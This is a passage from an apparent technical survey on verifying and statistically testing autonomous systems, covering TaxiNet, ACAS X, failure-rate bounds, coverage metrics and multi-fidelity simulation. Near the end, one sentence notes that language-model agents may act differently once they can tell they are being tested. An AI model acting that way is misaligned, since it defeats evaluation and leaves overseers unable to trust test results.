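Hudák and colleagues replace the network with a finite-state controller that they can check exactly. They first train a recurrent network by reinforcement learning and record its observations and actions over many runs. They then train a second network to imitate these decisions, using a memory that can take only a fixed number of values. They feed this second network every combination of memory value and observation, and read off the complete controller from its outputs. Storm combines the controller with the POMDP and solves the equations for the resulting Markov chain.

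The extracted controllers had only three memory settings but usually performed almost as well as the networks they came from. On a drone problem with 520,000 states, the network scored 0.61 in simulation, and the extracted controllers had an exact value of 0.58. SAYNT, a planning tool, reached 0.40 in the same half hour. The extracted controllers beat SAYNT on five of the seven problems, and SAYNT did clearly better on one, in which a rover collects rocks. When a single controller had to work across a large family of possible worlds, extraction sometimes caused a much larger loss in performance. Hudák and colleagues attributed one such loss to the limit on memory.

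The guarantee applies to the extracted controller but not to the network, because the two may disagree in situations missing from the recorded runs, and rare failures are likely to occur in those situations. An engineer who wants the guarantee has to deploy the controller instead of the network and accept slightly lower performance. The calculation also requires a full model of the world with a finite list of observations, which camera images don't provide.

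### A generative model in place of the camera

Aircraft taxiing has become the standard test case for policies that steer by camera. An aircraft with a camera on its wing rolls along a runway at 5 metres per second. A neural network called TaxiNet uses each image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. A simple formula turns the two estimates into a steering angle. The safety requirement is that the aircraft must not leave the runway.

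A proof requires a description of the images the camera could deliver in each position, and no formula provides one. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) trained a generative network to produce plausible images for a given position and heading, then joined it to the control network. The small version of TaxiNet they verified takes 8-by-16-pixel images, or 128 numbers, but the joined network has only four inputs, which are the position, the heading and two latent variables for everything else that changes the picture.

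The proof works roughly as follows:

1. The tester divides the possible positions and headings into 128 × 128 cells. With a runway 20 metres wide and headings within 10 degrees of straight ahead, a cell covers about 16 centimetres and 0.16 degrees.
2. For each cell, a verifier calculates bounds on the steering angle that hold for every position, heading and latent value in the cell.
3. These bounds and the equations of motion show which cells the aircraft could reach next.
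4. If no sequence of such steps from a cell leads off the runway, every run that starts in the cell is safe.

The verifier can overestimate where an aircraft might go, and the error can grow with each step. If the aircraft may enter either of two neighbouring cells, the verifier must calculate the next step from every point in both, including points the aircraft can't reach. After many steps, the calculated region may touch the edge of the runway even though every real run returns to the centreline. Smaller cells reduce this effect but require more computation.

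The guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce with its two latent variables between −0.8 and 0.8. The variables have no physical meaning, so nobody can say whether that range includes a wet runway or a long shadow. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) addresses this with a generator whose latent variables stand for physical quantities such as lighting, so researchers can state which conditions a proof covers. The new generator also reproduced unseen frames more accurately, with a structural similarity score of 0.90 for the runway, compared with 0.85 for the earlier generator, where 1 is a perfect match. The frames came from a simulator, and no proof relates the generator's images to those from a real camera.

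### A model built from measured errors

Pasareanu and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, leave out images altogether. They divide the aircraft's position into five classes and its heading into three. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images and counted which class it reported for each true class. The shares became the transition probabilities of a Markov model. TaxiNet was right about the position in 62% of images and about the heading in 70%, but its accuracy varied greatly between positions:

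| True position | Images | Reported correctly | Reported as centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far to one side | 398 | 25% | 38% |
| Near the centre, same side | 2,693 | 37% | 63% |
| Centre | 4,084 | 84% | 84% |
| Near the centre, other side | 3,304 | 66% | 34% |
| Far to the other side | 629 | 36% | 24% |

Wrong estimates tend to place the aircraft closer to the centre than it is, so the controller steers back too weakly or not at all. Averaging the error over all images obscures this because most images show the aircraft near the centre.

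A run-time check, which rejects images the network may not handle well, accepted 9,125 of the images. For an aircraft far to one side, the share of correct reports among the accepted images rose only from 25% to 30%.

This kind of model gives a probability of leaving the runway, which the generative approach doesn't, but it needs an assumption about how errors combine over time. In the PRISM code of *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), a related analysis of TaxiNet, the estimated position depends only on the true position at that moment, and the estimated heading only on the true heading. Given the true position and heading, errors in successive images are therefore independent. An aircraft far to one side would then appear to be at the centre in five successive images with probability 0.38⁵, or about 0.8%. If glare caused the error and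 persisted, the probability could be as high as 38%. The same problem arises with people who stay hidden from the cart.

A proof with a generative model doesn't assume that latent values are independent from one step to the next, because it covers every sequence of them, including one in which the same unfavourable light persists. However, it can succeed only if no permitted sequence leads to failure. For the cart, three misses are always possible when a person is present, so the proof must fail, and only a calculation with probabilities can give a useful result.

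Later work on taxiing tries to make the error probabilities more realistic. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) measures them separately for bright and dark scenes. For one of the four combinations of position and heading with published counts, 85% of the reports were correct in bright scenes and 11% in dark ones. A single average error rate would be wrong for both conditions.

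The same paper divides a run into scenarios, such as a bright stretch followed by a dark one, and looks for a bound ε on the probability of an error in each. A solver checks whether an aircraft still satisfies the bound after a scenario, given that it satisfied the bound beforehand and came through safely. If the check fails, the tester tries a larger ε. If it succeeds, the scenarios can occur in any order, and the probability of an error over k scenarios is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. For ε = 0.01 and ten scenarios, this limit is about 9.6%.

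Another response is to allow for uncertainty in the measured rates. The 25% for an aircraft far to one side comes from 398 images, so even if the images were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 30%. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) criticise verification that assumes bounded errors or a single known error distribution. They combine the model of perception used in a proof with a method for checking that model against data, and test this on a synthetic example and a standard control problem in which a car must climb a hill.

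*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) changes the system by adding a shield that restricts the agent's actions. It uses a taxiing simulation with 15 states and colour images of 240 by 320 pixels. Conformal prediction turns the network's output into a set of states that contains the true state with a chosen probability, and the shield restricts actions based on that set. This probability holds only for images like those used for calibration, so a network calibrated in daylight has no guarantee at dusk.

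### The proofs about ACAS X

*Adaptive Stress Testing* refers to two kinds of formal work on ACAS X, the aircraft collision avoidance system. Probabilistic model checking examines every state and path of a model with discrete states, such as the cart's chain. Hybrid systems theorem proving models the aircraft's motion with differential equations and the system's decisions with a state machine. It then proves safety through logical steps that can hold for a whole range of speeds and altitudes.

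Both can prove that a model contains no violation, but they have difficulty with large systems. The paper notes that people who apply them often simplify the model or examine only part of the system. This can exclude failures that a search found in ACAS X. A model in which aircraft fly straight can't contain the encounter in which a turn shortened the time to closest approach, and a model of two aircraft can't contain the conflict in which all three aircraft stay level. A proof about the advisory table for a known state doesn't cover an advisory based on a lagging estimate of the other aircraft's vertical rate.

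The search also relied on simplifying assumptions, such as perfect sensors and pilots who always followed instructions. But it could run the actual compiled prototype without a mathematical model of the software's internals.

### What a proof and a search can each establish

Anyone can replay a failure that a search finds, so it is certain within the simulator, but if the search finds none, the untried runs may still contain one. A successful safety proof covers every run of the model. If the proof attempt fails, the system may be unsafe or the verifier's bounds may just have been too loose, and the tester may not be able to tell which.

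One failing run can't refute a requirement that the probability of failure be at most 0.02, because the requirement allows some failures. Storm therefore builds a counterexample by listing the most probable failure paths in order until their total probability exceeds the limit. For the cart with a person present, each path with a single detection has a probability of 0.009. Two such paths total 0.018, and three total 0.027, which refutes the requirement. A search for likely failures can also produce such a counterexample, provided that the disturbances are discrete and each path has its own probability.

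Chakraborty and colleagues use this to let a fallible planner design a controller with a guarantee. Their program, CPLUS, works in a loop:

1. A planner based on sampling chooses an action for each of a number of observation histories.
2. A learning algorithm generalises these choices into a finite-state controller.
3. Storm calculates the controller's exact safety probability and returns failure paths if it is too low.
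4. The program looks for a point on these paths where the controller departs from the planner's advice, corrects it and repeats the check.

In one example, a robot in a small grid has to stay safe with a probability above 0.7. The first controller always moved right, so it left the grid within four moves with probability 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66. After one correction, a controller with four memory settings passed. The planner's advice needs no guarantee, because Storm checks the finished controller. In another test, a robot had to move right 50 times before turning. CPLUS found a controller with 53 memory settings in a little over two minutes, while PAYNT found none in ten minutes because the number of possible controllers grows very quickly with their memory. If the planner has no adequate policy, CPLUS may stop without finding a controller or never finish. It also slows down when there are many different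 observations.

Verification can also search for failures first and attempt proofs only for the starting states where it finds none. Akinwande and colleagues did this for a car that brakes for a stationary obstacle. A neural network estimates the distance from a 32-by-32-pixel camera image, and a learned controller sets the brakes 20 times a second. They divided distances of up to 60 metres and speeds of up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells. For each cell, the program first simulates many random starts and camera conditions. If one ends in a collision, it recalculates that run with higher precision and marks the whole cell unsafe. For the remaining cells, it attempts a proof by bounding where the car can go. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem, treats several steps together or works backwards from the collision.

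An earlier verifier by Cai, Fan and Bak had used the same grayscale image generator:

| | Proved safe | Failure found | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier verifier | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |

All but one of the 3,868 cells that the earlier verifier had left undecided turned out to be safe. The earlier verifier had failed to prove them safe because its bounds were too loose, and an engineer who treated every undecided cell as dangerous would have needlessly rejected more than a third of the starting conditions. Bounding where the car can go was enough on its own to prove 2,208 of these cells safe, and working backwards from the collision proved another 1,105. Bounds calculated forward from the car's possible positions grow looser with every step, so it helped to work backwards as well.

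The limits of the brakes probably explain most of the 3,464 cells with failures, which make up 35% of the grid. At full braking, the modelled car decelerates at 7.93 metres per second squared, so it needs about 57 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. A rough calculation suggests that no policy could stop the car in time from about 32% of the starting states.

For colour images, Akinwande and colleagues used their own generator. After 550 GPU-hours, the program had proved 4,677 cells safe and found failures in 3,498. It had analysed almost none of the other 1,825, and the researchers estimate that finishing would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total.

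They also had to replace the original camera network with a simpler one, because the original uses attention, which is hard for verifiers to bound. In a separate comparison with about 10 GPU-hours for each network, the program proved 120 cells safe with a small network of the simpler kind and 10 with the original. But the original misjudged distances in unseen frames by 0.17 metres on average, compared with 0.38 metres for the small network. A developer who chooses a network because it is easier to verify may therefore get less accurate perception.

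## What follows when testing finds no failure?

For most systems no proof is available, and the tester may have only a record of runs without a failure. The tester can use the number of runs to estimate an upper bound on the failure rate, but only if the runs were drawn at random from the disturbance model rather than chosen by a search algorithm.

### Clean runs drawn at random

A system with failure probability p passes one random run with probability 1 − p, and N independent runs with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. To rule out a failure probability of one in a thousand or more with 95% confidence, the tester chooses N so that a system that bad would pass at most 5% of the time:

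0.999ᴺ ≤ 0.05

The smallest such N is 2,995. For other small values of p, N is about 3/p, so N clean runs put an upper limit of about 3/N on p. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) calculates that testing to a target of one failure in a billion runs takes about three billion clean runs.

The survey by Corso and colleagues uses Hoeffding's inequality instead, which requires 2 · exp(−2Np²) ≤ 0.05. For a failure rate of one in a thousand, this takes about 1.84 million runs. Both calculations are valid, but Hoeffding's inequality requires more runs because it also has to hold for quantities that vary much more than the results of a system that almost never fails. The gap widens as failures get rarer. For one in a million, the exact calculation requires 3 million runs and Hoeffding's inequality requires 1.84 trillion.

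With a person present, the cart fails with probability 0.028, yet it gets through 100 runs without a failure 5.8% of the time (0.972¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.058). A tester needs 106 clean runs to rule out a failure probability of 0.028 with 95% confidence. The 95% is the chance that a cart this bad fails at least once in those runs, not the chance that a cart that passes is safer. If a hundred makers each built a cart this bad, about five would pass the 106-run test.

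The best-known application is *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the RAND Corporation. Its benchmark is the rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in ordinary US traffic. RAND notes that Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, so even this low rate means about 33,000 deaths annually. To demonstrate the benchmark rate with 95% confidence, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a fatal crash, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a magazine article on the report. That would take a hundred cars about twelve and a half years of driving day and night at an average of 25 mph.

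The calculation assumes that every mile carries the same risk and that miles are independent. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) point out that software updates and changing surroundings can break these assumptions. Simulated runs are cheaper than road miles, but they also have to be independent. A hundred runs that replay the same ten minutes of recorded sensor noise provide far less evidence than a hundred independent runs.

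*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that nobody would build such a car without taking many precautions first. It argues that the more realistic question is how much failure-free driving adds to the confidence that engineers already have. Zhao and colleagues describe a method for this called conservative Bayesian inference, in which engineers start from whatever partial belief they can justify and assume the worst about everything else.

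For example, suppose that design reviews justify 90% confidence that a system fails at most once in 10,000 runs. The worst case consistent with this is a 90% chance that the failure probability is exactly one in 10,000 and a 10% chance that it is just over one in 1,000. After 830 runs without a failure, the chance of the higher failure probability has fallen from 10% to 5%. The engineers can then be 95% confident that the system fails at most once in 1,000 runs, with less than a third of the 2,995 runs. This reduction depends entirely on the initial 90% confidence, so someone has to justify that figure.

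### Continuing after a failure

One failure in about 4,740 runs supports the same limit on the failure probability as 2,995 clean runs, one in a thousand, but only if the tester planned 4,740 runs from the start. A tester who plans 2,995 runs, sees a failure in run 1,800 and then extends the test gives the system a second chance to pass. A system with a failure probability of exactly 0.001 would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, and each further extension would raise this figure.

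Ray and Thakkar explain that a classical confidence interval is valid for one sample size, fixed in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that are all correct at once with the stated probability. The tester can therefore check the results after every run and stop at any time.

A tester can get such a guarantee from a series of imaginary bets. The tester starts with one unit of money and bets that each run will finish without a failure, at odds that would be fair if the failure probability were exactly 0.001. If the true probability is 0.001 or higher, the tester can't expect to gain, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. Reaching 20 units is therefore evidence, at 95% confidence, that the failure probability is below 0.001.

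If the tester bets all the money on each run, a clean run multiplies it by 1/0.999 and a failure reduces it to zero. The money reaches 20 times its starting amount after 2,995 clean runs, as in the ordinary calculation. If the tester bets only half the money each time, reaching that amount takes about 5,990 clean runs, but a failure halves the money, and about 1,390 more clean runs recover the loss.

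### Runs chosen by a search

None of this applies to the runs of an ordinary search, because the formula assumes that each run fails with probability p, whereas a search chooses its runs based on earlier results. For example, a search that always gives the cart two detections and varies only the third look would never find a failure.

In *Part-X*, Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021) describe falsification methods as best-effort and see the lack of a guarantee as a major obstacle to using them in certification. For example, the ACAS X testers could not tell whether the 82 of 100 encounters in which their search found no failure were safe.

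The random simulations of the same system found no failures, but they do support an upper limit on the failure probability. If there were roughly 140,000 runs, as estimated earlier, the average failure probability over those 100 starting situations was at most about 2 in 100,000. The search found failures in 18 encounters, which is consistent with this limit because failures can exist and still be very rare. Adding more runs from the same starting situations wouldn't extend the limit to other encounters. If 3% of all encounters were of some much more dangerous kind, a sample of 100 would still have a 5% chance of containing none of them.

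A search that finds no failures is better evidence if the testers know how often it finds faults that exist. They can estimate this by planting known faults in the system. If the search finds 45 of 50 planted faults, it would probably miss a similar real one about one time in ten. But testers can plant only faults they have thought of, and the real ones may be harder to find.

### Does the most likely failure limit the others?

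Koren and colleagues derive a bound from the most likely failure, but it holds only if the search has found the true optimum, which testers can rarely confirm. Even then, the bound applies to the probability of each failure path separately, not to their sum. For the cart, the sum is 0.028, while the most likely path has a probability of 0.009.

The difference grows quickly with the length of a run. If the cart takes twenty looks, its most likely failure is any one sequence of ten detections and ten misses, which has a probability of 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹. There are 184,756 such sequences, plus less likely ones with more misses. Together they give a failure probability of about 7 in a million, about 200,000 times that of the single most likely sequence.

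When the number of possible runs is finite, the failure probability can't exceed that number multiplied by the probability of the most likely failure. For the cart with three looks, this bound is 8 × 0.009 = 0.072. With twenty looks, it is about 37 in a million, roughly five times the true value. The tester can use the bound without knowing which runs fail, but still needs the probability of the actual most likely failure, not just the most likely one found.

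Continuous disturbances can't be counted one by one, so the search compares their probability densities. Suppose a measured distance has a normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 metre, and a car crashes if the error is between 2.00 and 2.01 metres or below −2.2 metres. Among the errors that cause a crash, 2.00 metres has the highest density, so a perfect search reports it as the most likely failure. But the narrow band has a probability of only 0.0005, while errors below −2.2 metres have a probability of 0.014, about 26 times as much. The ranking can also change if engineers express a disturbance on a different scale, for instance by using the logarithm of the rain rate instead of the rate itself.

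### Measuring coverage

When failures are too rare for testers to estimate their probability, or nobody has a disturbance model, testers sometimes measure how thoroughly their tests cover the possibilities. Suppose a pedestrian may step into the road at any time in a 10-second run, and the tester has tried having them step out at 1, 2, 3 and 9 seconds.

Dispersion is the largest distance from any point in the space to the nearest test. Here it is 3 seconds, because a pedestrian could step out at 6 seconds, which is 3 seconds from both neighbouring tests. Four evenly spaced tests would reduce it to 1.25 seconds.

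Star discrepancy measures how unevenly the tests are spread. The tester subtracts each region's share of the space from its share of the tests and takes the largest difference. The interval from 1 to 3 seconds contains 75% of the tests but only 20% of the time, a difference of 0.55, which is the largest for any interval. Subtracting this from 1 gives a coverage of 0.45.

Dispersion is hard to compute when there are many disturbances, so Corso and colleagues describe an average version on a grid of n points with spacing δ:

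C = 1 − (1/δ) · (1/n) · Σⱼ min(dⱼ, δ)

Here dⱼ is the distance from grid point j to the nearest test. The result depends heavily on the grid. The same four tests have 73% coverage with grid points every 5 seconds, 50% with points every 2 seconds, and 36% with points every second. A requirement of "90% coverage" therefore means little unless it also specifies the grid.

Coverage reveals gaps, such as the one between 3 and 9 seconds, but Zhao and colleagues emphasise that it doesn't translate into a failure probability. To conclude that the untested points are safe, the tester has to know how quickly the outcome can change between tests. If shifting the pedestrian's starting time by one second changes the miss distance by at most 2 metres, and the car missed her by more than 6 metres in all four tests, then no starting time leads to a collision. Policies with sensors and thresholds often break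 this assumption, because a single missed detection can turn a safe stop into a collision.

Covering every sequence of disturbances is impractical for long runs. The pedestrian simulation with 300 disturbances has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations even if each disturbance takes only two values. Testers can measure coverage of the simulator's states instead, but many states may be unreachable, since a car can't be at every position at every speed. Coverage might therefore level off at 30% however long the test runs. For this reason, researchers also track growth, the increase in coverage per additional test, and stop when it becomes very small. Slow growth may mean that the tests have covered nearly every reachable state, but it may also mean that the search is failing to find the ones that remain.

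Coverage of the world's states also leaves out what the policy remembers. For the cart, the world has only two states, "person" and "nobody". Two runs, one in each state and with every look correct, cover both states at all three looks, so the tester can report full coverage without having seen a failure. The cart's memory adds ten combinations of the number of looks and the number of detections, which makes 20 pairs of world state and memory. Covering these pairs takes at least eight runs, including two that must end in failure because a person is present and the cart makes no more than one detection.

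A tester can list the cart's memory settings, but a recurrent network may store hundreds of real numbers that the maker doesn't disclose. Covering the disturbance sequences would indirectly cover the memory too, but there are far too many sequences to test. A tester can instead choose a few features of the history that are likely to matter, such as the number of consecutive missed detections, and measure coverage of those features together with the world's states.

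### Repairing and testing again

Engineers usually fix the failures they find and then run the same scenarios again. This checks the repairs, but a clean result doesn't support the 3/N limit. Suppose a policy fails in 5% of random scenarios, and a test of 300 finds 15 failures. The engineers repair all 15 and the second test is clean, so the formula would give a limit of 1%. But if each repair works only for the scenario that prompted it, the policy still fails in almost 5% of new ones. This can easily happen when engineers train a neural network on the scenarios it failed, because the network may learn those cases without learning the general rule.

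The limit is valid only if the tester draws new runs after the last repair. New runs still aren't enough if the engineers keep producing versions until one passes. A version with a failure probability of 0.001 has a 5% chance of passing 2,995 new runs. If ten such versions each get a separate test, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. The tester can allow for this by limiting the chance of a false pass to 0.5% in each of the ten tests, which raises the number of runs per test from 2,995 to about 5,300.

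The number of repaired failures also doesn't measure how much safer the system has become. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation, on average. Fixing a thousand of these would prevent as many failures as fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years. A search aimed at coverage may find mostly faults that rarely cause failures, while random testing tends to first find those that cause them often.

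Zhao and colleagues distinguish debug testing, which looks for faults to fix, from acceptance testing, which draws scenarios as they occur in operation and measures what remains. Acceptance testing can also use scenarios sorted into categories if the tester knows how common each category is and samples realistically within it. Statistical models can instead extrapolate the trend in reliability as engineers remove faults, but Zhao and colleagues warn that these models can occasionally be seriously wrong, especially for very reliable software.

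### Guarantees for tests that adapt

Some methods choose tests adaptively and also give a statistical guarantee. Part-X (Pedrielli et al., 2021) divides the input space into boxes and fits a Gaussian process to the robustness values in each. It classifies a box as safe or failing when the model's uncertainty is low enough, and keeps splitting the others. It then estimates the share of the space that leads to failure and bounds the size of the misclassified part. The method assumes that the system always responds the same way to the same input, that robustness is continuous within small regions, and that the fitted models describe it well. The estimated share is a volume, so it equals the failure probability only if all inputs are equally likely.

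Ray and Thakkar combine sampling with proof. In their example, a solver proves that a safety monitor can fail only on inputs of 50 or more, which make up 0.57% of its operation. The program then samples only those inputs, so each run provides as much evidence as 176 ordinary ones. For a target of one failure in a billion, this would reduce the number of clean runs needed from three billion to about 17 million. A confidence sequence keeps the result valid no matter when the program stops.

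The guarantee requires a sound solver, and the published tool also needs a deterministic program with a finite set of whole-number inputs that vary independently and have known probabilities. A simulator can count as deterministic if its random seed is treated as an input. The evaluation used small programs. Of 601 in one public collection, 126 remained after Ray and Thakkar excluded those that the tool couldn't handle, that didn't finish in time or that had no variable input. The tool determined the exact failure rate for 59 of the 126. For a large neural network, the solver would probably prove very little, and the method would amount to ordinary sampling.

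*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) uses the betting idea and lets the auditor choose each test freely. A failure mode here is a group of cases that makes up at least a set share of operation and has average performance below a threshold. The auditor picks a suspicious group, draws a random case from it and bets that the system will fail. Suppose the system must succeed in 90% of cases, and the auditor bets as if it succeeded in only 50%. Each failure then multiplies the auditor's money by 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each success by 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. Two failures in a row multiply it by 25, enough to reject the claim that every group meets the standard.

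Such tests can't establish average performance, because the auditor looks for hard cases. Passing the audit is also weaker evidence than failing it, since it shows only that this auditor's strategy did not settle on a failing group within a set budget. Concluding that no such group exists requires assuming that the strategy would eventually find one if it existed. Zhou and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, the conclusion holds as the budget grows without limit, and they warn against claiming general robustness after a weak audit. The guarantee doesn't cover groups smaller than the set share, which matters for systems that fail one time in a million.

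*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) instead limits the probability that the next run shows a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. For the cart with a person present, failures with two misses and failures with three could count as different kinds. Before any failure has been seen, the probability of an unseen kind is the full probability of failure, 0.028. After one failure with two misses, it falls to 0.001, although the cart is no safer than before. The method also provides a limit that stays valid however often the tester checks it.

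Its basic version requires independent runs under the conditions of actual use, so it doesn't provide a guarantee when a search finds no failures. An extension lets the mix of tasks differ from actual use if the tester knows how it differs. Developers can repair failures during the test and count everything the repair covers as already seen. But the limit relies on the probability of unseen failures never rising during testing, and a repair that introduces a new kind of failure would break this condition.

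## How far does a result from simulation hold in the world?

If a policy completes 2,995 random simulator runs without failing, a tester can say with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in a thousand such runs. The same limit holds on the road only if the simulator's physics, sensors and disturbance model are accurate enough, the specification covers the harms that matter, and the company deploys the same software it tested, under the same conditions.

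### What a result assumes

Errors in a simulator's physics matter most when a run passes by a small margin. Suppose a simulated car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, so it stops from 15 metres per second in about 14 metres. On a wet road that allows only 5 metres per second squared, a real car needs 22.5 metres. If the simulated car stopped with less than about 8 metres to spare, the real car would hit the obstacle.

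The disturbance model determines how much weight each failure gets in the estimated failure rate. The cart's model puts a person at one crossing in five, so the cart fails at 0.2 × 0.028 = 0.0056 of all crossings. Outside a school where a person is present at two crossings in five, the rate doubles to 0.0112 with the same sensor and policy. Engineers can easily correct this kind of error by counting how often a person is present and recalculating the rate, without repeating the simulation.

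If the specification omits a harm, runs that cause it count as safe. A specification that forbids only collisions, for example, accepts a car that stops on a railway crossing.

An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is designed for, such as city streets in dry weather. Results from tests inside this domain don't carry over to snow. Partial observability adds a difficulty, because a car restricted to dry weather has to detect rain with its own sensors and may fail to detect that it has left its domain.

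A simulation result applies only to the version of the policy that was tested. A retrained network can fail where the old one succeeded, so an update can invalidate earlier tests. Even an unchanged policy may act differently after deployment if it can tell when it is being tested, which is a concern with language-model agents.

### Measuring how sensor errors cluster

Engineers can measure a sensor's average accuracy from labelled images, but the cart's safety also depends on whether misses cluster. Suppose each look detects 90% of people on average, and some people stay hidden during all three looks:

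| People hidden throughout | Cart's failure probability with a person present |
|---|---|
| none | 0.028 |
| 0.4% | 0.030 |
| 1% | 0.033 |
| 2% | 0.039 |
| 5% | 0.058 |

The cart meets a requirement of at most 0.03 only if no more than about one person in 250 stays hidden. Testing single images can't establish this, so the engineers have to record whole crossings with a person present and count those with three misses. Three misses occur in 0.1% of crossings if the errors are independent, and in about 0.5% if one person in 250 stays hidden. The engineers need roughly 2,000 recorded crossings to tell these rates apart with about a 5% chance of error either way.

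Causes that last longer are harder to measure. A camera that records ten frames a second for ten hours produces 360,000 frames. But if the light changes only every ten minutes, the recording covers just 60 lighting conditions. Glare that occurs in one condition out of a hundred would more likely than not be missing from the data.

Measuring the detector's errors also requires knowing where the pedestrian really was. Labellers often work from the same images as the detector, so if a van hides a pedestrian from the camera, they don't label her and nobody counts the miss. A second camera across the street would solve this, but few recordings include one. The errors depend on how the vehicle moves, so measurements from a car with a human driver may not apply to a policy that brakes later and sees pedestrians from closer up.

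If the data can't determine the correlation, a tester can calculate the probability for a range of correlations, as in the table. This shows how much correlation the system can tolerate, which is more informative than a single probability calculated by assuming no correlation.

### From a cheap simulator to an accurate one

An accurate simulator models the sensors in detail and runs the vehicle's complete software, which makes each step slow. Multi-fidelity search reduces the number of slow steps by looking for failures in a cheap simulator first. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing and the Backward Algorithm*, transfer these failures to the accurate simulator with the kind of backward training that also improved the failures found by Go-Explore:

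1. Adaptive stress testing finds a failure in the cheap simulator.
2. The algorithm repeats the same disturbances in the accurate simulator and starts a new search ten steps before the end of the run.
3. Each time this search finds a failure, the starting point moves back four steps, until it reaches the beginning of the run.
4. If the search finds nothing within a fixed number of training rounds, the starting point moves back anyway. After five such moves in a row, the algorithm rejects the original failure as spurious, meaning that it came from the cheap simulator's inaccuracy.

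Rejecting a spurious failure often takes little computation, because the first searches cover only the last few steps of a run. Koren and colleagues don't report what share of the low-fidelity simulator's failures were spurious, so it isn't clear how much computation a search would save if it had to discard many of them.

They tested the method on a simple driving policy approaching a crosswalk, with a different simplification in the cheap simulator each time:

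| Simplification in the cheap simulator | Cheap steps | Accurate steps, direct search | Accurate steps, backward algorithm | Share of direct search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps of 0.5 instead of 0.1 seconds | 25,600 | 44,800 | 19,760 | 44.1% |
| State rounded to one decimal place | 57,200 | 46,800 | 13,320 | 28.5% |
| No tracker | 112,000 | 44,800 | 18,600 | 41.5% |
| Simple noise instead of a simulated lidar | 100,000 | 135,000 | 6,330 | 4.7% |

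Starting from the network trained in the simulator that takes less compute reduced the first three shares to 34.0%, 6.1% and 6.1%. In some other attempts, however, this approach found no failures, while a new network did.

The time saved depends on how much faster the less accurate simulation steps are. In the tracker test, the search used 112,000 fast steps to avoid 26,200 accurate ones, so the method saves time only if a fast step takes less than about a quarter as long as an accurate one. This condition is easy to meet when the accurate simulator is detailed, because its steps are slow. In NVIDIA's DriveSim, the search took ten hours for 4,060 steps, or about nine seconds per step.

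The search can overlook failures that have no counterpart in the low-fidelity simulator. If that simulator has no tracker, for example, none of its failures can begin with a tracker losing a pedestrian. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that this bias could lead to a serious underestimate of the total failure probability, but consider it much less of a problem when the aim is to find a likely and instructive failure. A failure that transfers to the high-fidelity simulator may still not occur on a road.

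### Pairing simulated and real runs

Real runs can correct a simulator's results. In paired testing, the tester runs some scenarios both in simulation and in reality, and many others only in simulation. With r for a real result and s for a simulated one, such as the miss distance, the estimate of the average real result is

average r over the pairs + β · (average s over the extra runs − average s over the pairs)

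The second term corrects the estimate when the paired scenarios happen to be easier or harder than usual. If every simulated miss distance is a metre too large, the error cancels because the formula uses only the difference between two simulated averages. More complicated errors make the simulator less useful, but they don't bias the estimate if both groups of scenarios are random samples from the same distribution.

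The constant β depends on how strongly the real and simulated results are correlated. With the best β and a very large number of extra simulated runs, the variance is multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, 100 real runs are about as informative as 526 without the simulator, compared with 133 at a correlation of 0.5 and only 102 at 0.15. For rare failures, 100 real runs would probably contain none, so the tester couldn't estimate how well simulated failures predict real ones.

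Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, use the formula to search for failures instead of estimating an average. There are too few expensive tests near any one scenario to average their results, so the method trains a model on all the tests and uses the model's predictions for r. Each round starts with scenarios unlike those already tested. The method keeps the ones with a high corrected estimate of danger, groups them into clusters and tests one scenario from each cluster on the expensive system. It then trains the model on the new results.

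The expensive system was real in only two of the four tasks:

| Task | Cheap system | Expensive system |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | replay that the policy's actions don't affect | simulation that responds to the policy |
| Picking up objects | one visual simulator | another with a different appearance |
| Walking at a commanded speed | simulated four-legged robot | the real robot |
| Detecting vehicles | synthetic copies of driving recordings | the real recordings |

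Parashar and colleagues report that their method found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods. The results for the real robot are less clear. With 30 tests, about 60% of the scenarios their method chose were failures, compared with 50% for an earlier method, BAMS. That difference is no larger than the variation between two repetitions. Their method had a clearer advantage for severe failures, which made up about 20% of its tests and none of BAMS's.

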